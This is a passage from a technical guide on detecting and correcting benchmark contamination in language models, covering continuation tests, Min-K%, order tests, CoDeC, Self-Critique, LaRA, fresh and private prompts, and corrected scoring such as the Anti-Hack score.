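The clearest sign of leakage is a model that writes out test questions that were not in its input. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports testing four public base models for this on 20 benchmarks. The team gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then switched off everything that normally ends an answer, so the model kept writing until it reached a length limit. A program compared the output with the rest of the test set, ignoring any question already in the input.

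A test item counted as leaked only if the model wrote the whole question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, with no differences except in capitalization and spacing. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count.

The table gives the share of each test set that leaked.

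| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

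ERNIE's outputs are strong evidence that it trained on benchmark test data. After solving one HumanEval problem, the model wrote out the next four in the benchmark's order, with their solutions and a misspelling ("examble") from the original. After one OpenBookQA question, 14 of the next 15 items it wrote matched the benchmark completely. The test-set order suggests that it had trained on the test file itself rather than on scattered quotations.

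WinoGrande is an exception because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one can work out the other. All four models had similar match rates, including the two with few matches elsewhere. Running the test on several models helps to expose such coincidental matches.

A rate of zero is much weaker evidence, because a model may have trained on an item without reciting it in this test. The strict rule can also miss a leak. HumanEval+ contains the same programming problems as HumanEval, but its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE wrote out 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, yet only 6.1% counted as leaked.

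### Adapting the test to open-ended requests and chat models

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have no reference answers, so the test must rely on prompts alone. This makes the test more sensitive. On HumanEval, counting every fully reproduced question raises DeepSeek's rate from 9.1% to 22.0% and Hy3's from 6.7% to 18.9%. But relying on prompts also allows more coincidental matches, because a model could write a short, common request without having seen the benchmark.

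To check whether a base model has trained on AlpacaEval, a researcher could prompt it with a list of five AlpacaEval instructions, let it continue the list, and search the output for the other 800. A single match could come from any of the five projects that supplied AlpacaEval's instructions. Several long matches in AlpacaEval's order would be strong evidence that the model had trained on the benchmark file.

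Chat models are harder to test this way because their training teaches them to stop after an answer. The four base models in the experiment received plain text without a chat template. Someone with a chat model's weights can also omit the template, but the model's later training may have suppressed the recitation, so finding none is even weaker evidence that the benchmark did not leak.

A researcher could also test for leakage with the Magpie method, in which a chat model writes its own user requests. The researcher would generate many thousands of requests and search them for n-gram matches with benchmark prompts. The method requires control over the conversation template, which commercial chat services rarely allow.

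A chat model may also recite the rules used to grade it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats a test by Schaeffer and Räuker on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the model list the instructions it received for a task. On 34 of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, the list included a rule that appears only in the hidden tests. One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the model listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task mentioned none.

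A capable model could guess some of these rules. The previous version, Kimi K3, listed hidden rules on only six tasks, which gives a rough idea of how often guessing succeeds, though a newer model may guess better. Schaeffer and Räuker also found that when they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following the old one, which is harder to explain by guessing. The same approach could work for any instruction-following benchmark with a private rubric.

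### Min-K% and the benchmark-order test

Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning make the training text more probable, so a text that a model has trained on should contain fewer surprises. Min-K% is a common test based on this idea. It assumes that memorised text rarely contains very improbable tokens, as Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*. The test has four steps:

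1. Give the model the benchmark prompt and record the probability of each token, given the tokens before it.
2. Keep the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, such as the lowest 20%.
3. Average the logarithms of those probabilities.
4. Flag the prompt if the average is above a threshold, which the researcher sets using similar prompts that the model cannot have seen.

If E is the set of tokens kept in the second step, the score is:

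Min-K%(x) = (1 / |E|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in E

If each word counts as a token in the 15-word request for an apology about a late birthday cake, the 20% with the lowest probabilities is three words, perhaps "apology", "birthday" and "two". If one model gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.02, the score is −5.1. If another gives them 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is −2.3, which makes it more likely that the second model has seen the prompt. But a stock request such as "Write a poem about love" would score high in almost any model.

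The benchmark-order test, which Oren and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the need for a threshold by testing a whole benchmark at once. The order of the prompts in a benchmark file is often arbitrary, so a model that has not seen the file should find the published order no more probable than any other. The researcher does the following:

1. Join the prompts in their published order and compute the log-probability of the whole text.
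2. Shuffle the prompts and compute it again, for example 999 times.
3. Count the shuffled versions that are at least as probable as the published one.

The p-value, which measures how surprising the result would be for a model that had not seen the file, is:

p = (shuffled versions at least as probable + 1) / (shuffled versions + 1)

If four of 999 shuffled versions are at least as probable as the original, p is 0.005. This would be strong evidence that the model had trained on the file, as long as the published order is arbitrary. MT-Bench fails this condition because it groups its questions by category, and any model may assign a higher probability to text in which similar questions are next to each other. Shuffling only within categories fixes this, but each follow-up question must also stay with its first question.

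The order test is useful for detecting a benchmark file in pre-training text. It is unlikely to find prompts that leaked through preference pairs, because developers normally shuffle the pairs before training, which destroys the order.

### CoDeC

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) also tests a whole dataset. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) base the method on the observation that an example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps a model predict the next example, because it shows the style and format. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds little and can disrupt the memorised sequence.

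The test measures the average log-probability of a benchmark item's tokens, first with the item alone and then with another item from the same benchmark placed before it. It ignores the item's first ten tokens, where the switch between texts could affect the result. The score is the share of items that become less probable with the added context:

CoDeC score = share of items x for which log p(x | another item) < log p(x)

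Zawalski and colleagues tried CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. They report AUC, the chance that a test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen seen case than to a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. CoDeC reached 0.999 across all the models, compared with 0.785 for Min-K%.

These figures are for whole datasets, and the seen and unseen datasets often differed in kind. The seen ones included parts of large pre-training collections, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks, news and websites. Fine-tuning four models on chosen datasets gave more convincing evidence, raising the score for each dataset above 90%. Each dataset was the same before and after fine-tuning, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the change.

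A high CoDeC score doesn't prove that the benchmark leaked. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had not seen. CoDeC therefore can't distinguish a model that trained on the test from one that trained on very similar material.

They treat a score above 80% as a warning sign and recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, especially those whose items have little in common. AlpacaEval's instructions are very varied, so a score near 50% would be weak evidence of leakage unless other models scored much lower. Scores are stable with 100 items, so the benchmarks are large enough except for MT-Bench, which falls slightly short with 80 questions.

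### Why reinforcement learning weakens these signals

Reinforcement learning rewards a policy for answers it generates itself, so training on a leaked prompt may not make the prompt more probable, and the researcher has no fixed answer to check.

Tao and colleagues added test questions to the reinforcement-learning data of several models, then adapted older detection tests to use each model's own answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Min-K% and perplexity, which measures how improbable the whole text is, did no better than guessing, with average AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51.

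Reinforcement learning can also hide leakage from an earlier stage of training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with answers from a stronger model. Min-K% and two related tests could then distinguish the leaked questions from the other half with an average AUC of 0.73. After the model was trained on clean data with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, the average fell to 0.58. With more GRPO steps, the tests performed close to chance.

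The contaminated model still scored higher after the evidence of the leak had disappeared. Its average accuracy after GRPO was 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that had clean data in both stages. Failing to detect leakage after reinforcement learning is therefore no reason to trust the score.

Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the effect to the way GRPO limits its updates. GRPO collects answers from one version of the policy and then updates the policy several times. For each token, it computes a ratio:

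ratio = probability under the current policy / probability under the policy that wrote the answer

If the ratio moves too far from 1, GRPO clips it, which reduces that token's influence on the update. According to their analysis, clipping mostly affects unusual successful answers, which are more common on unseen questions. More typical answers then have more influence, and the policy becomes more confident on the unseen questions, where it had more room to improve. This shrinks the confidence gap that the tests rely on.

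Two comparisons support this account. RAFT, which trains on a model's successful answers without these ratios, did not close the gap, but adding the ratios and clipping did. Further supervised fine-tuning on clean data also failed to hide the leak, so the model had not just forgotten the questions.

Leaked questions can be hard to detect even without reinforcement learning. Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked reasoning. Scores rose sharply, but most leakage tests did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they had not seen.

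### Self-Critique and LaRA

Self-Critique, the test that Tao and colleagues propose, relies on a different side effect of reinforcement learning. A policy that has repeatedly earned reward on a prompt tends to settle into one way of answering it. The test checks whether the policy can change its approach when asked:

1. The policy answers the prompt, always choosing the most probable next token.
2. The researcher shows it that answer and asks for a different solution.
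3. For each answer, the researcher records the entropy at every token, which measures how uncertain the policy was about what to write next.
4. A high similarity between the two entropy sequences suggests that the policy trained on the prompt.

If p(v) is the probability of token v at step t, the entropy at that step is Hₜ = −Σ p(v) log p(v). The final score is the cosine similarity of the two sequences, multiplied by the ratio of the shorter answer's length to the longer answer's length.

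Self-Critique's average AUC over four sets of mathematics and logic problems was 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for the best older test. The two competition-mathematics sets had only 15 leaked and 15 clean problems each, so their results are imprecise, but the advantage also appeared on the logic sets, which had 100 problems each. Self-Critique gave almost the same results with only the probabilities of the three most likely tokens at each step, so it could work with a commercial service that reports them.

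LaRA (Layer-wise Representation Analysis) examines a model's activations instead. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, compare a prompt with several similar ones. They blank out key information in each, so the cake prompt might become "Write a short apology email to a customer whose [BLANK] arrived two days late." They then take three measurements at every layer of the network:

- **Shift:** how far the activations move when the information disappears, relative to the similar prompts. A larger shift suggests that the model depends on memorised details.
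- **Direction:** the cosine similarity between this movement and the average movement for the similar prompts. A higher value points to leakage.
- **Rigidity:** how little the activations vary between paraphrases of the blanked prompt. Less variation than for the similar prompts points to leakage.

The method converts each measurement to a common scale using prompts known to be clean, then averages the results over all layers to get the prompt's score. Gwak and colleagues tested three public models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, using 30 problems from each model's training data and 30 from a 2026 competition.

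| Test | Eurus (AUC) | LIMR (AUC) | Olmo (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Min-K% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Self-Critique | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| LaRA | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 |

No test worked on all three models. With 60 problems, an AUC has to be above about 0.65 to be clearly better than guessing, so LaRA succeeded only on LIMR. Even there, LaRA may have detected that the training problems and the competition problems came from different sources, as well as any leakage.

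The results for the older tests also look suspicious. Perplexity and Min-K% measure nearly the same thing, yet their AUCs add up to almost exactly 1 for each model. This would happen if one of them was scored in the wrong direction, in which case Min-K% may have done about as well as perplexity.

Even at its best, LaRA would be hard to use on individual prompts. On LIMR, it found 46% of the training problems at a 5% false alarm rate. If 40 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions had leaked, a test with those error rates would flag about 18 leaked instructions and 38 clean ones.

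### Membership tests on preference data

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, but Tao and colleagues also tested preference data. They tried to identify which prompts had been in the training data of versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback with four methods. PPO is the standard reinforcement-learning method with a separate reward model, while TDPO and RTO assign credit to individual tokens. The table shows the AUC for each detection test, including Recall, an older test that measures how a prefix of unseen text changes the probabilities.

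| Test | PPO | DPO | TDPO | RTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Min-K% | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Recall | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Self-Critique | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

An AUC of 0.62 is far too low to decide whether one prompt leaked. It could still be enough to detect that a whole benchmark had leaked, because errors on individual prompts average out. With 100 benchmark prompts and 100 unseen ones, a clean model's expected AUC is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.04, so 0.62 would be almost three standard errors too high.

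This test works only if the unseen prompts closely resemble the benchmark's in topic, length and difficulty, since differences in these could also change the score. It also cannot reliably detect small leaks. If only a tenth of AlpacaEval had leaked, the expected AUC would be 0.512, which is 0.012 above chance. The standard error would be larger, at 0.014, even with all 805 instructions and as many unseen ones.

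These tests check for prompts in a policy's training data, but they don't show whether the policy learned any benchmark labels. They also don't apply directly to a standard reward model, because it doesn't output token probabilities.

### Rewritten and fresh prompts

A researcher with access only to a model's answers can change the benchmark and see whether the score falls. If a model has memorised a good answer to the cake prompt, that answer will be less useful when the prompt is changed so that the customer received the wrong cake and wants a refund.

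Paraphrasing a prompt may reveal a model that depends on exact wording, but a model that learned the answer can keep its advantage if the same answer still works. In LeakScale, the exposure effect was almost unchanged after a paraphrase. A better rewrite changes what a good answer must contain. For IFEval, the researcher can change the numbers in the constraints, because policies trained on one range of values do worse on another.

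MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo published in October 2026, applies this idea to coding agents. It alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between the original and altered tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

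Those falls don't show how much the models had overfitted, because the altered tasks may simply be harder. To separate the two explanations, the researcher needs a comparison model that is unlikely to have trained on the benchmark:

extra fall = (tested model's fall from old to new prompts) − (comparison model's fall)

Kimi fell only 2.5 points more than DeepSeek, and DeepSeek may have overfitted too. On a preference benchmark, the baseline model must also answer the new prompts, and the same judge must grade both sets. Otherwise, a change in the baseline or the judge could look like evidence of leakage.

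Entirely new prompts are the most general test, since a model can't have memorised them. They are becoming common in coding. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February. An audit had found serious faults in the tests or problem statements of 59.4% of 138 problems, and there was evidence that leading models had memorised the reference solutions. ExpertCrowd-SWE consists of 100 tasks that engineers wrote for the benchmark. The solutions are unpublished, and 76 of the tasks are private.

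A test that uses new prompts needs many of them. With 805 AlpacaEval instructions, 805 new ones and one comparison model, the standard error of how much further the tested model's score falls than the comparison model's can be as high as 3.5 points. The researcher could then reliably detect only effects of about 10 points or more, while many training methods differ by three or four points. Rewriting the original instructions can be more precise, because each new prompt is paired with an original of similar difficulty, but it will miss some of what a model has learned.

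A large extra fall also can't distinguish leakage from benchmaxxing, which has the same effect.

### Removing a redundant instruction for reward models

In July 2025, Zhilin Wang tested Skywork's reward models by making a small change to part of JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges and reward models. That part contains 154 pairs of answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Each prompt ends with an instruction to write the chosen letter five times in a row, such as "KKKKK", so that a program can easily extract the answer. Wang removed this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. Each answer still included its chosen letter once, so the correct answer should have been as easy to identify as before.

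| Reward model | Original accuracy | After removal | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, version 0.1 | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, version 0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

The four related models provide the comparison that the MaxxBench results lack. All four lost some accuracy, so the repeated letters evidently helped reward models in general. But the 40M model lost about eight points more than the others did on average. It had trained on 14 million more preference pairs than the second model in the table, and its lead over that model disappeared with the redundant instruction.

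Each pair is worth 0.65 points, so the 40M model lost 21 pairs overall and the second model lost seven. If about 30 of the 40M model's verdicts changed and 15 of the second model's, the standard error of that 14-pair difference would be between six and seven. The difference is probably real, but 154 pairs are too few to be sure.

The result suggests that the 40M model had overfitted to the JudgeBench format, but it doesn't show how this happened. The model could have trained on JudgeBench's own pairs or on other data with the same unusual instruction. Wang concludes that it "possibly (but not definitively)" trained on benchmark data.

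A researcher could run a similar test on a reward model before using it to rank MT-Bench answers. The researcher would first measure how often the model agrees with MT-Bench's public expert votes, then collect new votes on answers to similar new questions and measure agreement again. If agreement falls much further than it does for two or three reward models whose training data is known, the model is a poor choice for the reference ranking. Changing only the wording of the questions would be cheaper, but a reward model that had learned which answers won could still pass.

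### Choosing a test by level of access

| Access | Tests to run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a chat service | Rewritten and fresh prompts, requests to list hidden rules | Can't separate most leakage from benchmaxxing |
| Probabilities of the model's own answers | Self-Critique on the whole benchmark | Needs closely matched unseen prompts |
| Probabilities of any text the researcher supplies | The order test and CoDeC, with Min-K% as a weaker option | Reinforcement learning can hide the signal |
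| Full weights of a language model | Continuation first, then the probability tests | No match does not mean no leak |
| Scores from a reward model | Rewritten pairs and new human votes | Small samples |

A researcher who starts an alignment experiment from a public base model should test that model before training it. The base model is the easiest version to examine because it will continue a list of prompts and reinforcement learning has not yet changed its probabilities. The researcher can search the data added later. LaRA also needs the full weights, but its results are too uneven to justify rejecting a model.

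A limited budget for testing a closed chat model is best spent on new prompts and at least two comparison models with public training data. If the closed model's lead disappears on the new prompts, researchers should not rank it by its score on the old benchmark, whatever caused the change. If the lead remains, they can base the comparison on the new prompts without knowing whether the old ones leaked.

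## Correcting and reporting results when leakage is found

When a search or a test turns up leaked prompts, the researcher has five remedies, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Remedy | What has to be true | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on cleaned data | The search found everything, and the base model is clean | Compute for several training runs |
| Test on fresh or private prompts | No model has seen the new prompts, and they resemble the old ones | Writing prompts and re-testing every model |
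| Re-rank on unflagged prompts only | The unflagged prompts are clean, and training on the others did not affect them | Less precision, and sometimes a change in difficulty |
| Give flagged prompts no credit | The search found everything; the result is a worst case | Clean ability counts as cheating |
| Disclose the leak and limit the claim | Readers can judge how much the leak matters | A weaker conclusion |

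A researcher can combine them, and should disclose the leak whichever of the others they choose.

### Retraining on cleaned data

Retraining is the only remedy that fixes the model as well as the score. Wang, Li and colleagues compared clean and contaminated training by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 clean examples, and separately on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six whole benchmarks. The clean model averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks, while the contaminated model averaged 53.3% despite having a slightly smaller training set. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, reached 61.2%, so a high score alone was not evidence of leakage.

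In an alignment experiment, the researcher has to retrain every policy in the comparison on the same cleaned data, keeping each policy's original settings. If the leak was in a reward model that labelled the preference pairs, the researcher has to retrain that model first and then relabel the pairs.

One retraining run per method may not be enough. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) deliberately leaked 100 school mathematics questions to each of four small models and repeated the training with four random seeds. For the same model and questions, the measured effect of the leak varied by 8 or 9 points between seeds. A single retrained policy could therefore gain or lose several points by chance, and the researcher might attribute the change to the cleaning.

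Retraining a policy also does not remove leakage from benchmark text in the base model's pre-training data. The researcher would have to change the base model or use new prompts.

### Why rewording the prompts is not enough

Rewording old prompts is the easiest way to get new ones, but it can leave much of a leak's benefit in place. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, leaking a question raised accuracy, relative to unleaked questions, by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. A researcher who compared the two wordings would have seen only the six-point difference. For StableLM-2-1.6B, the gain was larger on the paraphrases (21 points) than on the original wording (18), so this comparison would not have revealed the leak.

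More elaborate changes do not reliably help either. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of updating a benchmark, from replacing synonyms to having a language model write new questions based on the old ones. They fine-tuned ten models on five benchmarks and measured two things:

- **Fidelity** is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result before and after the update.
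- **Resistance** is the share of updated questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the original benchmark.

Resistance and fidelity both compare results question by question, because average accuracy can stay the same while results on individual questions change. Suppose a clean model solves only questions 1 and 2 of a five-question test, and only questions 4 and 5 of the updated version. Its accuracy is 40% both times, but fidelity is only 20% because question 3 alone has the same result on both versions. No update method significantly improved resistance on all five benchmarks, and none combined high resistance with high fidelity.

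These experiments used questions with fixed answers, but a good answer to an open-ended request can also remain good when the request is paraphrased, so a fresh prompt needs to ask for something different.

### Fresh and regularly renewed prompts

Prompts written after the models finished training can't have leaked into their training data. Expert questions are expensive to write. Sun and colleagues note that GPQA's 448 questions cost over $120,000, or about $270 each, and that a later benchmark set aside $500,000 for its questions. Ordinary user requests should cost far less, and a reward model can rank answers to them without reference answers. The larger expense may be collecting new human votes, which are needed because votes on the old prompts don't show how well the reward model ranks answers to the new ones.

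Scores on the new requests are not comparable with published scores. If a policy's win rate was 48% on AlpacaEval and is 43% on the new requests, the new requests may just be easier for the baseline. Every model in the comparison therefore has to answer the new set.

A regularly updated benchmark spreads this work over time. *LiveBench* (2024) has about 1,000 questions in several categories, including instruction following, and scores responses against objective answers without a judge. Each monthly update replaces a sixth of the questions on average, so the whole set changes in about six months. New questions stay private for a month.

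About five-sixths of LiveBench is public at any time, so most of it could be in the training data of a model trained last month. Scoring only the questions published after the model's training data were collected gives the best protection. Replacing the questions also makes progress hard to track, because scores six months apart may come from entirely different questions.

### Private prompts

Keeping prompts private protects them for longer, but only against some kinds of contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five kinds and argues that a private test set prevents only the first, in which the test items themselves enter training. In the other four, the model trains on the source an item came from, trains on later news that reveals the answer, trains on many items with the same pattern, or finds the answer during the test. For instruction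 following, the main concern is training on items with the same pattern, such as prompts that use IFEval's types of constraint. Finding answers during the test matters if the policy can search the web.

Private prompts can also leak through testing. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that a company may store the prompts that evaluators send to its model and train later models on them. Unlike a commercial judge, a reward model running on the researcher's own hardware avoids this risk during scoring. But if one of the policies is a commercial model, the researcher still has to send the prompts to an outside company.

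Secrecy also makes errors harder for outsiders to find. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems built by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Only 12 of the 338 problems are public, so other researchers had little chance of finding most of those errors.

FrontierMath also shows how access to a benchmark can be unequal. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI can see the problems and solutions for all but 50. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that the contributing mathematicians did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Epoch AI said in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that a verbal agreement kept the material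 out of training, and that the 50 unseen problems were an extra safeguard.

The holdout is a weak safeguard because it has only 50 problems. The standard error of the difference between a model's scores on the 50 unseen problems and the other 250 can be almost 8 points, so a gap of 15 points could be due to chance. The holdout therefore could not rule out a moderate advantage, though this is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

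A private set may also measure something slightly different from the public one. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation of 13 benchmarks in which private test sets narrowed the gap between scores and real capability by varying amounts on some benchmarks and widened it on others. Where the gap widened depended on differences that the modellers had built into the private sets, so the simulation shows only that a private set can widen it.

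*LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that developers can still test many versions against a closed benchmark and publish the best result. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes keeping the items secret while making the procedures public, which a small project can do:

1. Write or collect the prompts before seeing any results, and publish how.
2. Publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone edited the prompts.
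3. Test each model once, with settings fixed in advance.
4. Release the prompts with the paper, so that others can check them against the hash. Another project then has to write its own.

### Re-ranking on the unflagged prompts

If the researcher cannot get new prompts, they can recompute the ranking from the scores already collected. In the earlier worked example, a reward model scored models A, B and C on five prompts. Suppose a search finds prompts 1 and 4 in A's training data, but not in B's, C's or the reward model's. A scored 2.0 and 3.0 on those prompts, which account for 5.0 of its 6.7 total points.

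| Scoring rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, all five prompts | 1.34 | 1.04 | 0.76 | A, B, C |
| Mean reward, prompts 2, 3 and 5 | 0.57 | 1.07 | 0.93 | B, C, A |
| Average win rate, all five prompts | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | B, A, C |
| Average win rate, prompts 2, 3 and 5 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.67 | B and C tied, then A |
| Average win rate, A's flagged prompts counted as losses | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | B, C, A |
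| Average win rate, flagged prompts left out of A's comparisons only | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.60 | B, C, A |

Every correction puts A last, but the corrections rank B and C differently, even though neither model had trained on any of the prompts. B beat C on both flagged prompts. Dropping those prompts for every model discards these two wins and leaves B and C tied. Counting the prompts as losses for A keeps B's wins over C, but also gives B and C two extra wins each over A.

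The correction in the last row avoids both problems by comparing A with the others on the three clean prompts, and B with C on all five. B beats A on two of three prompts and C on four of five, so its average win rate is (0.67 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.73. Of the three win-rate corrections, this one is best when the leak affects only some models. If the reward model had trained on the flagged prompts, its scores for every model would be suspect, and every comparison would have to exclude those prompts.

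Dropping prompts also changes the test. C had not changed, but its mean reward rose from 0.76 to 0.93 because its two lowest scores were on the dropped prompts. B's lead over C shrank from 0.28 to 0.13. Models' scores on the remaining prompts are therefore comparable only with each other.

On a real benchmark, the flagged prompts are unlikely to be a random sample. Popular requests are copied more often and may be easier. *Excess Separability* (2026) warns that the properties that make an item informative are related to its chance of having been scraped from the web, so the remaining prompts might separate models less well. If removing the flagged prompts greatly changes the order of the clean models or the gaps between them, the flagged and remaining prompts differ in more than leakage.

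A smaller test is also less precise. B leads A by 0.50 on the three remaining prompts, with a standard error of about 0.36, so the corrected results can't establish which model is better. They show that A's first place depended on the flagged prompts, but not that A is the worst model. In general, the standard error is proportional to one over the square root of the share of prompts kept. Removing 30% of AlpacaEval's prompts would widen the confidence intervals by about 20%, and removing half of MT-Bench's would widen them by about 41%.

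A leak can affect scores on prompts that did not leak, which is a harder problem. The fine-tuning experiments on MuSR, described earlier, raised scores on held-out items by around 10 points. In a separate CleanScore experiment, training SmolLM2-360M on the published wording of half of 120 mathematics questions gave it a two-point advantage on the published wording over rewritten versions. The advantage was no larger on the questions it had trained on than on the rest. A leak can also lower scores on unleaked prompts. When Opoku and Banahene leaked questions to OLMo-2-1B, its accuracy on the unleaked ones fell by 34 points in one run, because the narrow training had damaged its general ability. The unflagged score therefore estimates how the trained model does without direct exposure, not how a clean model would have scored.

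Finally, researchers have to flag prompts without reference to the scores. Someone who looks for leaks only where A did surprisingly well will lower A's rank even if nothing leaked.

### The Anti-Hack score

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a harsher correction, the Anti-Hack score, which marks every leaked item wrong and keeps the total number of items the same:

Anti-Hack score = items answered correctly and not flagged as leaked / all items

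In the continuation test, a model kept generating text after its answer, and the flagged items are those it wrote out. The strict rule flags an item only if the model reproduced both the question and the reference answer, while the loose rule requires only the question. The table shows the average over 20 benchmarks for the four base models.

| Model | Original | Anti-Hack, strict rule | Anti-Hack, loose rule |
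|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 | 60.93 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 | 71.06 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 | 76.41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 | 74.45 |

ERNIE falls from first to last under either rule, and Hy3 moves from third to first. The size of ERNIE's fall is a poor estimate of how much leakage inflated its score, because a capable model would have solved many of the leaked items anyway.

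For example, on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, ERNIE had the highest original score of the four models, 59.2%, and the lowest Anti-Hack score, 32.8%. Of the 448 questions, 155 (34.6%) had leaked to ERNIE. The published figures imply that it answered about 76% of those correctly and about 50% of the other 293. DeepSeek and MiMo, with no complete matches on GPQA, each scored 50.9%. ERNIE's lead therefore disappears when the leaked questions are left out, but nothing suggests that it is 18 points worse than its rivals. Its Anti-Hack score is so low because it counts all 155 leaked questions as wrong, which implicitly assumes that ERNIE could not have answered any of them without the leak.

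The matching rule can matter even more. Under the strict rule, ERNIE's Anti-Hack score is 3.66 on HumanEval and 78.66 on HumanEval+, which has the same questions but some different reference solutions. Under the loose rule, the HumanEval+ score falls to 1.22. Leaving out the leaked items would be no better here, since only six HumanEval questions would remain.

The Anti-Hack score also subtracts coincidental matches, including those on WinoGrande, where paired sentences make matches poor evidence of leakage. The WinoGrande matches account for about half a point of DeepSeek's average loss of 1.5 points, and about half a point of Hy3's loss.

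The score can also be higher than the model would have earned without leakage, because the model keeps full credit for any leaked item it did not recite.

### A rule for preference benchmarks

A preference benchmark needs a different rule because it has no wrong answers. Scoring a flagged prompt as zero assumes that the baseline's answer was better, which nobody has shown. A policy with no relevant advantage over the baseline would win about half the time. When policies are compared with each other, penalizing one also raises the others' scores. In the worked example, marking A's flagged prompts as losses raised B's win rate from 0.60 to 0.80.

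Giving zero reward makes even less sense, because zero could be a very good score on one prompt and a bad one on another.

Excluding the flagged prompts from the affected policy's comparisons gives a better main result than counting them as losses, which is still useful as a stress test. Suppose a policy wins 50% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and its clean rival wins 44%, and 40 of the 805 prompts leaked to the policy. Even if the policy had won all 40, counting them as losses would lower its win rate by only 5 points, and it would still lead by one. Direct exposure on those prompts could not explain the whole lead, although spillover to other prompts might, and the remaining one-point lead could be due to chance.

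### What published disclosures leave out

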